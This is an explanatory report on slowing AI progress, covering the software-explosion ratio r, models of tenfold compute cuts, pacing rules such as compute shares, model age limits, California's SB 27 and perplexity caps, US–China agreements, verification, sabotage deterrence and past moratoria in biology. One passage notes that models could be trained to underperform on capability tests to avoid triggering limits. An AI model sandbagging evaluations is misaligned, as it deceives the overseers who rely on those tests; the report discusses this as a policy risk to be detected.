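Whether a software intelligence explosion could begin depends largely on a ratio called r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) defines r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose AI does all the research and its effort doubles. If r is above 1, algorithms become more than twice as efficient, so the same chips can do more than twice as much AI research, and the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the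 last, and the speed-up fades.

Estimating r requires knowing how fast algorithms have been improving, which is highly uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues infer a gain of about 3.5 times a year, but their 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 37 times.

Some of that gain may also depend on growing compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a method for saving memory. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern. It became important once models were much larger. If compute had stayed fixed, most of its benefit would never have appeared, which is evidence against a software-only speed-up.

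Davidson thinks that correcting for scale only slightly lowers the estimate of algorithmic progress, and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 operations and next year's model with three times as many. Matching the new model with the old algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the smaller scale, they might be 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the gain remains. This conclusion relies on a guess that companies compare models trained months apart, too short a time for compute to grow much. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

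Algorithmic progress in these models also includes gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of each year's public training methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data raised compute efficiency 12-fold and better methods raised it 3.7-fold. These runs were far smaller than frontier runs, so the split may differ at the frontier. But if data matters nearly as much there, a limit on experiments would leave part of this progress unaffected, because people can collect and filter text with relatively few chips.

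### The faster progress of 2026

If AI capabilities start improving faster while compute keeps growing at the same rate, growth in compute cannot fully explain the change. Two bodies of evidence from late 2026 bear on this.

The more dramatic change is in *pretraining loss*, a measure of how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. (*Perplexity* expresses the same thing on another scale.) OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used them to calculate that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

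A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could have applied the ideas it had accumulated to chips it had been using poorly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If gw is right, the slow rate before February includes years of failure, and the factor of seven overstates how much faster research has become.

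Loss is an incomplete measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success.

Capability accelerated during the years when OpenAI's loss barely moved. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40 percent faster that October. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused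 on.

AI systems were not yet good enough at programming in 2024 to explain this, so the new training method is the likely cause. That is also a problem for the simple model, because it assumes a steady relation between compute and capability, and a new method can raise the capability that companies get from a given amount of compute.

The second body of evidence, METR's assessment of Anthropic, tests the assumption more directly because METR also saw figures for compute. METR tentatively attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance rather than to faster growth in compute. The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this, arguing in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single, roughly twofold speed-up. OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, so Anthropic's might be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving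 later.

The dispute matters for forecasts because a gain from adopting a new method happens once, while AI assistance could increase with every model. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist had not seen, but says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

On either explanation, the strict link between compute growth and capability growth probably no longer holds, at least at Anthropic. This suggests that slower compute growth would cause less delay than Whitfill and colleagues calculate, unless diminishing returns to compute make up the difference. It doesn't demonstrate a software-only speed-up, because compute was growing the whole time. A limit on compute would still slow research done by AI, because AIs doing research need chips both to run on and for their experiments.

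### A tenfold cut in research compute

The AI Futures Model, the simulation behind the AI Futures Project's forecasts, includes AI labour, but its results depend on many uncertain quantities. METR's *Notes*, a collection of short research updates, includes a simplified version with eight parameters. In February 2026, this version predicted that AI would do 99 percent of AI research by about 2032.

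In simulations with a modified version of the full model, if a company's research compute fell to a tenth and stayed there, progress would be about 6 times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8. Research compute means the chips used for experiments, running AI researchers and training new models, and the cut reduces all three equally.

The modification matters because a common shortcut fails for sudden cuts. Many models of AI progress multiply all the compute a company has ever used for training by the current efficiency of its software. Reducing the compute total tenfold would treat the company as if it had lost most of what its existing models can do. Leaving the total alone understates the slowdown, because the calculation then applies each new algorithm to training runs that finished years ago, and the cut appears to slow progress by only about half or less.

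A better method counts improvements only when the company spends compute on them. Let K be the capability of its best model, measured in effective compute. If T is the rate at which the company spends training compute and S is the efficiency of its software, then

dK/dt = T × S.

The growth rate of capability is therefore TS/K. When T falls to a tenth, so does this growth rate. It then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while K hardly moves. Eventually capability grows at the same rate as software, which can be called s. At that point TS/K = s, or

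K = TS/s.

Software follows the same kind of law as in the simpler model. Its growth rate is s = R/S^β, where R is research effort and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Research effort is proportional to compute raised to the power ε. If ε is 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute reduces research effort by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

Now compare the restricted company with an unrestricted one at the same level of capability, K. Let N be the number of times slower the restricted company improves. Its T is a tenth as large and its s is an Nth as large, so the equation K = TS/s requires its software to be 10/N times as efficient. It has to make up for missing chips with better algorithms. But better algorithms are harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β, and research effort has fallen by a factor of 10^ε. Multiplying the two gives the slowdown:

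N = 10^ε × (10/N)^β

Collecting the powers of N on one side gives

N = 10^((ε+β)/(1+β)).

With ε = 0.5 and β = 1, N is 10^0.75, or about 5.6. N approaches 10 if ideas rapidly become harder to find (large β), and falls towards 10^ε, here about 3.2, if they hardly get harder to find (small β).

For a cut of another size, that size replaces the 10 in the formula. With the same ε and β, the results are:

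| Research compute falls to | Progress is slower by a factor of | An 18-month takeoff period lasts |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 1.7 | 2.5 years |
| one quarter | 2.8 | 4.2 years |
| one tenth | 5.6 | 8.4 years |

At the simulations' central estimate of N = 6, the 18 months become 108 months, or nine years. The 80 percent interval runs from just over five to twelve years.

These figures compare a company on a tenth of its compute with one whose compute stays at the original level. The true difference could be larger, because a company at full speed would normally keep adding chips, and because some advances might require training a new model from scratch, which takes much longer on fewer chips. It could also be smaller, because the calculation assumes a fixed split of compute between training, experiments and AI researchers, while a real company would move its remaining chips to wherever they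 helped most.

The value of ε comes from a poll of AI researchers, so it is weakly supported. Uncertainty about how fast software is improving today affects the result even more. The stage at which the cut happens seems to matter less. In a simulation of a cut two years before AI fully automates software engineering, the median slowdown was about 5.

### Limits that slow early or late progress

A nine-year takeoff would require the limit to hold for nine years. AI Futures Project proposed less drastic measures for the United States. Some of them would slow the early part of the takeoff more than the late part, when the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

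The delay from a full pause is the easiest to estimate. The best models stay at about the same level during the pause, so a one-year pause delays later milestones by up to a year, depending on how much time companies make up afterwards. The government could impose it early or late in AI development. To evade it, a company would have to train models in secret.

If a company must use at least 70 percent of its compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, at most 5 percent remains for capability research. AI Futures Project assumes that lessons from the safety research advance capability about as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on capability research would, making the effective share 10 percent. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research. Going from 64 percent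 to an effective 10 percent is a 6.4-fold cut, which produces a fourfold slowdown under the formula above.

Most of that extra time would come while AI capabilities are still relatively low. Early in the takeoff, an improvement might take six months at full speed, so a fourfold slowdown would add 18 months. Later, when AI does most of the research, a similar improvement might take two weeks, and the same slowdown would add only six weeks.

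A percentage limit also loosens as companies buy more chips. Suppose a limit reduces a company's capability research from 64 percent of its compute to 15 percent, a 4.3-fold cut. If the company's total compute doubles every six months, it will have as much research compute as before after slightly more than a year. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the lasting delay is about that long, however many years the limit stays in force. Larsen and Dean use a different model and get a similar result, roughly estimating that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid phase of AI progress by a year. A limit on the absolute amount of compute would not loosen this way.

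Companies could evade the minimums by disguising research as something else. A customer might use a model to generate training data and sell it back to the company, or the company might train on records of what customers asked. AI Futures Project would ban both and give auditors extensive access to check how companies used their chips. Telling safety research from capability research is harder, since much work is both. Requiring companies to publish the research they do with their safety allocation is meant to solve this, because a company that used the allocation for capability research would pay for discoveries that its competitors got free. But the same rule discourages companies from using their best algorithms in safety experiments, where the details might leak. The group would therefore begin with a safety minimum of around 5 percent and raise it to 25 percent only if the arrangement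 worked.

The nine-month age limit on models used for AI research has little effect while AI contributes little to that research, but the effect grows as AI contributes more. Suppose the newest model makes research 1.3 times as fast and a nine-month-old model makes it 1.2 times as fast. The rule then slows research by about 8 percent. If the newest model made research 10 times as fast and the older one 4 times, the rule would slow it by 60 percent. Because no model could help build its successor until it was nine months old, each cycle of recursive self-improvement would take at least that long.

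The age limit therefore allows faster progress than the compute minimums when AI capability is low, and slower progress when it is high. It should also be easier for sceptics to accept, because it has little downside if AI never speeds up research much. The nine-month limit is three times as long as the longest waiting period reported for Amodei's proposal.

It is hard to decide what counts as AI research. For example, an engineer might ask a new model to fix a program that also runs experiments. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to judge such cases by looking at what a model was doing. It would like to exempt testing and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

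SB 27, a California bill from December 2026, would cap the share of compute used for frontier research and impose a waiting period on new models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained at least one very large model. The waiting period would restart whenever a developer changed a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a company could not keep improving an old model and still count it as old.

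Pachocki has suggested limiting results instead of inputs. Developers would agree on levels of pretraining loss and promise not to pass each one until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. This would catch gains from better algorithms, which a compute cap misses, as well as gains from more chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied by publishing the company's own loss curve, but noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Companies could respond to the limit by doing more reinforcement learning, as the gap between GPT-4o and o3 shows.

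Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think current pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also describe how a company could cheat on a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinitely bad perplexity on ordinary text, yet could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and a company could unintentionally affect the score by changing how it splits text into pieces. The three researchers would still welcome the limit as a start, because it would slow part of development and companies could add further limits later.

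AI Futures Project would prefer a monthly cap on the risk each company creates. The cap could tighten as the danger grew, but it would work only if someone could estimate the risk.

### Why the starting date matters

A limit can slow only the progress that remains when it takes effect. If development would take another t months at full speed and the limit slows it by a factor of N, the delay is (N − 1) × t. A fourfold slowdown adds 54 months if it starts with 18 months to go, but only 18 months if it starts with six months to go.

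By this arithmetic, starting earlier is always better if the limit can last, but often it can't. The United States, for instance, might be able to hold back for only about a year before foreign competitors caught up, and an early start could use up that year before the most dangerous stage. AI Futures Project expects earlier limits to lengthen the wait for fully automated software engineering more than they lengthen the takeoff period that follows. That would make starting early a poor choice if most of the danger lies in takeoff.

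In July 2026 the group was confident that strict limits should begin roughly when AI fully automates software engineering. Its members' median dates for that ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members clearly favoured imposing strict limits immediately, while others expected little or no benefit from doing so. All of them wanted to try moderate limits immediately so that governments and companies could learn how to run them.

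Waiting for the milestone is risky because a government may change its mind, or may agree that AI has reached the milestone only after companies have passed it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A company could also train its models to do badly on the tests to avoid triggering a limit. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by giving the models extra training on the tested tasks and by checking the company's research for signs of it.

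By December the case for waiting had weakened within the group. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The group had also shortened its forecast. If AI systems overtake human researchers during 2027, a limit that began in January 2027 would cover most of the remaining progress towards that point, while one that began a year later would come after it.

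## Rivals, agreements and enforcement

A limit on American companies delays the world's most advanced AI only until developers elsewhere catch up. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American ones. They use American researchers' algorithms and *distillation*, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would soon run out of new things to copy.

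### How long a lead lasts

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this into a formula. Suppose the leader halts while it is ahead by a gap G in capability. Each month the follower closes a fixed amount, a, through its own research, plus a share, δ, of the remaining gap by copying. It catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months. For a six-month lead to become a 12-month wait, copying must supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the moment of the halt. The follower then starts out almost five times as fast as it could go alone, and slows to its own speed as the gap closes. With a four-month lead the share would be 94 percent, and with an eight-month lead 58 percent. Nobody has measured these shares. They follow from the AI Futures Project's estimates, which are rough judgments.

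Once the follower catches up with the leader, it has nobody to copy. In Gan's full simulation, it then progresses at only 13 percent of the pace the leader would manage at the same level. In one run, the leader pauses for 36 months just after AI has fully automated software engineering. The follower overtakes it after a year, but the leader resumes after the pause and still reaches expert-beating AI first, in month 39.6. Without the pause, the leader would have reached it in month 18, so the pause delays expert-beating AI by nearly 22 months even though the follower never stops.

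On this account, the one-year figure is the limit on how long the United States can pause and stay ahead, while the worldwide delay could be longer. But the run assumes a weak follower, whose own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7 percent of its compute. That seems low for China. If copying supplied only 41 percent of the follower's progress, the follower would catch up in 7.6 months and progress faster afterwards.

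Model theft weakens the case for both pausing and racing. If a follower steals a paused leader's best model, it catches up at once and the leader no longer has a year to spare. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign government, according to AI Futures Project, so if they race ahead, China might steal each new model soon after it is trained. A country that slowed down while it rushed to improve security could end up with a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

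The choice of limit also matters more when a rival keeps going. In Gan's simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race and 29 percent if the leader spends a 12-month pause on safety research. A monthly ceiling on risk raises the chance to 97 percent, and a rule that only older models may do AI research raises it to 87 percent. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which lets the follower catch up when the systems are most dangerous. This counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for late delay, at least for a country acting alone. These figures depend on the assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by stepping in to stop it. Without that assumption, the 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 99 to 94 percent.

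### Slowing a rival

A country can also gain time by slowing a rival. The United States already restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, or with a parent company there. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers that have American parent companies. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says the rule should stop companies from using remote access to get around the restrictions.

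The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. It may keep some access, since the government can grant licences. A longer gap between releases does not prove that research has slowed by the same factor.

As a rough illustration, if the rule did halve the speed of all Chinese research while copying continued as before, the formula above would give a catch-up time of about 16 months instead of 12. In Gan's full simulation, which covers milder measures, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the rate of copying adds 2.9. Better security at American companies might therefore delay a follower as much as chip controls would, and the two can be combined.

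### When racing pays

Chip controls take it for granted that the rival will race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with showing in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Gan's paper on agreements gives a simple version for two countries. Each values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. They share control equally unless only one of them advances, in which case that country gets all of it. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Each country's payoffs are:

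| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

If both countries pause, for instance, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2. Each country gets more by advancing, whatever its rival does, so both advance and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

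Carlsmith thinks the real situation may be less hopeless because, as Grace also argued, a country that races alone can still destroy itself. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. Rushing makes sense if the rival is rushing, but if the rival is patient, it adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, and winning may not be worth that.

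A small change to Gan's numbers has the same effect. If one country racing alone creates a 35 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 20 percent, advancing alone yields 2.45, slightly less than pausing together. Each country then does best by copying the other, a situation known as a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each side expects the other to do. A government that insists its rival will never stop may make that rival less likely to stop.

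Carlsmith's argument, like Grace's, depends heavily on what leaders believe. He concedes that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will race regardless, and would not even want a deal for everyone to slow down.

Companies within one country face similar incentives. In Gan's model of competing companies, V is the amount of cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. Under a rule that binds every company, the industry gains from another month as long as V exceeds r, the monthly cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent. A company in a race stops waiting much sooner, once V falls to

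V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, π is the share of the industry's expected gains that goes to the winner, and κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning. The first term is N times r because a company counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates. The second term is the incentive to take the winner's share from competitors. With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 percent. A racing company therefore requires 33 times as much risk reduction from a month's delay as the companies would if they decided jointly.

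Gan chose κ so that a race between companies matches the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under the best common rule, takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6 percent, though these figures depend on the assumed danger and on how fast safety research works.

In the model, if one company slows down, its competitors also slow down, but by less. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54 percent, because the companies respond by moving more compute into capability research. More competitors also shorten the timeline, from 28 months with two companies to less than 15 with four.

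In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources, ways for firms to bind themselves and a cautious public competitor can each improve outcomes in some circumstances. Gan also cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

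Companies that agree among themselves to slow down face legal risk under competition law. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A speed limit set by law would largely avoid the legal risk, because companies would be obeying a statute rather than making a deal with competitors.

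### What an agreement would have to verify

No higher government can impose a limit on the United States and China, so they would have to agree on one and check compliance themselves. AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could delay transformative AI by years and potentially decades.

Talks between the United States and China have not come close to limiting AI development. After a summit in September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also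 agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included this. The dialogue and incident channel could help negotiators later, but neither slows development.

Verification would begin with locating the chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry that tracks each advanced chip from factory to user, and identity checks on buyers. This is feasible partly because, as Carlsmith notes, the supply chain depends heavily on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, and the chipmaker TSMC.

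Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. A data centre used to answer customers' questions can look much like one used to train a new model. AI Futures Project wants engineers to develop network taps, which monitor the data moving through a facility, and equipment that restricts chips to running finished models. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest hardware that stops after a set amount of calculation, but acknowledge that it is not ready. AI Futures Project warns that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time to convince the other that it had stopped.

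The remaining problem is compute that no inspector knows about. Ordinary devices are a minor part of it for now. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. Nobody could do that in secret. AI chips missing from the registry are a more serious danger, which grows every year as algorithms improve.

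Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A secret project with a fraction f of the leader's compute would then match a paused leader after

t = 8 × log₂(1/f)

months. With 10 percent of the compute, that is 27 months. With 1 percent, it is 53 months. The estimate of eight months is uncertain, with a range of 5 to 14, so the project with 10 percent might need anything from 17 to 47 months. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress by taking away researchers and experiments, though AI that does its own research could speed it up again.

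Regulators could respond by lowering the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts reduce it whenever a model reached a known level of performance with less compute than before. But at the same eight-month rate, the limit would have to fall to a sixty-fourth of its original level within four years, and inspectors would have to watch ever smaller facilities. Carlsmith expects that a large coalition could hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but doubts that this would work for decades.

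Approving new models would create another risk of leaks, because countries would have to show their methods to each other's inspectors, and those methods could end up in a secret project.

### The time left to respond

Detecting cheating helps only if the other country still has time to respond. In Gan's simulation, chips continue to accumulate while both countries observe the pause, so the later the follower starts cheating, the less time it needs to catch up. It would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the leader's lead stays the same.

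Gan uses the payoffs in the table to work out how much monitoring is enough to deter cheating. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if the other country notices and resumes the race, while complying yields 2.5. Cheating therefore stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5. If inspectors would discover a violation at an average rate of m per month, the chance that they find it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Reaching 32 percent takes mw = 0.38, so halving the time available doubles the detection rate required.

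Neither country will spend more on monitoring than its gain from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At Gan's assumed price, that pays for enough monitoring only while the time to respond is at least 6.9 months, so the agreement becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. At half the price it could last almost 32 months, and at twice the price the countries would never sign.

These dates come from invented payoffs and are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. A 32 percent chance of detection is also a weak safeguard, since a government that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. But the model shows what would help an agreement last. If both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement fails after 10.9 months, which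 suggests that limits on chip production would extend it. More equal rivals have less time, since a follower six months behind with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, too soon for the agreement to start at the assumed price.

A threat to race if a rival cheats also has to be believable. In Gan's analysis using the simulation's own risks, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that caught its rival cheating early on would rather keep waiting than race. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research.

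### Deterrence by sabotage

A country could sabotage a rival's AI project instead of racing it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage could restrain the great powers even without a treaty. If one country came close to superintelligence, its rivals would expect it either to dominate them or to lose control of the system. They would have reason to disable the project first, and a country that understood this might not try to build superintelligence. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

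Possible attacks include tampering with training data, cyberattacks on cooling systems and, in the extreme, missile strikes on data centres. These attacks are hard to defend against. A large data centre deep underground can take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage the work before it was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues regard a voluntary moratorium as unrealistic because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because neither side could verify the other's restraint. The threat of sabotage could support an agreement by giving a country leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine a facility's code and report only whether it complies. Such inspections would leak fewer secrets, which is a concern of Carlsmith's. He adds that countries could deliberately build approved data centres where the other side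 could strike them.

Deterrence works only if each side knows what will provoke an attack and can tell an AI project that threatens it from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to spell out how they would escalate. This fits poorly with their interest in covert attacks that look like normal training failures, since a government that blames a software bug will not be deterred. The attacker must also find its target, which is difficult if the project is small and uses efficient algorithms.

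Carlsmith calls the arrangement "dangerously unstable", in part because countries might learn to defend their projects, and warns that attacks could lead to war between great powers. Sabotage seems more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement than as a substitute for one, because it might stop an open bid for superintelligence but would not keep development at a safe pace in the years before.

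### What enforcement costs

Carlsmith worries most that restraining AI could concentrate power. Domestic regulation is a smaller concern because a regulator could approve AI models without controlling them, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. No neutral body can easily do this between countries. Governments might merge their AI projects into one, or a single country might gain military supremacy and impose the limits on everyone else. Either way, a small group could end up controlling the most powerful AI.

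Surveillance is another drawback of enforcing a slowdown. Controlling compute requires inspectors in factories and data centres. Making sure that nobody is secretly improving algorithms would require watching researchers, which Carlsmith finds much more frightening. Democracies might also lose their lead by holding back, and Carlsmith thinks people concerned about safety have been too quick to dismiss the danger of permanent authoritarian rule.

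An unrestrained race can also concentrate power in the company or government that wins it. Carlsmith replies that a slower pace would give countries time to adapt their checks and balances, and that a treaty could divide oversight among independent bodies whose powers expire after a set period.

Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, rejects the charge that chip controls would create a surveillance state. He compares them to the American rules for medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers register with the government and accept inspections. A month's supply still costs $14, and most people never notice the rules. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. The US government introduced several such controls in January 2026, including identity checks on chipmakers' customers, without much public protest.

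Alexander accepts one real loss of freedom under Plan A, a ban on new *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. To keep power dispersed, the plan would make companies publish their research so that others with enough compute could build comparable systems. He admits that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the publishing requirement.

The comparison with medicines is a good answer to objections to registering chips, but it does not cover monitoring research, which Carlsmith fears more. Chip controls might be enough on their own for the first few years. After that, as algorithms improved, governments would have to either extend the controls to more ordinary computers or monitor researchers, so a longer slowdown would restrict liberty more.

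## Technologies that societies have held back

Societies have restrained other technologies, and two collections of cases inform the debate over whether they could restrain AI. AI Impacts, the research group where Grace works, runs the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The project has studied three in detail: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (2022) surveys a wider range of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built for any reason, including cost and bureaucratic infighting. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more study.

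### Moratoria in biology

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Some of them feared that a laboratory bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments, such as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. According to a history that *Historical Examples of Opposition to Technological Progress* quotes, everyone complied. In February 1975 scientists, lawyers and officials debated the danger for three days at Asilomar in California. They decided that most of the work could resume under safety rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years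 when the feared accidents did not happen.

The moratorium lasted about seven months, and the scientists who observed it gave up little. Few laboratories could do the experiments, none had a product close to sale, and the scientists who stopped had chosen the limits themselves. Compliance became harder as competition grew. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later said it had destroyed the results and started again.

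The US government's pause on *gain-of-function* research lasted longer but covered less. These experiments make a virus more infectious or more deadly, usually to learn how it might evolve in nature. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the government stopped funding experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let 10 of them continue. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals one at a time. Virologists disagree about how much harm the delay did, because they disagree about whether the experiments help prepare for a pandemic. In May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research.

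The pause applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories could continue without violating it. Its scope was also open to dispute, because officials had to judge in advance what an experiment might produce. In 2016 the NIH decided that the pause did not cover work on bat coronaviruses that EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit, planned with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Critics still contest that decision. A regulator trying to block dangerous AI training runs would face a similar difficulty, because developers don't know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it.

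Heritable gene editing changes a human embryo in ways the child can pass on to later generations. Restraint on it has survived one open violation. In 2015 an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to start such pregnancies before researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

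About 70 countries prohibit heritable genome editing. They give up little, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead. This restraint may be weakening. By 2025 American start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, while three professional and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium.

Some people once thought human cloning was inevitable too. Karpf recalls in *The myth of technological inevitability* that WIRED magazine routinely told its readers so between 1997 and 2002, and that Microsoft's chief technology officer compared the fear of clones to racism. No scientist has yet produced a verified human clone.

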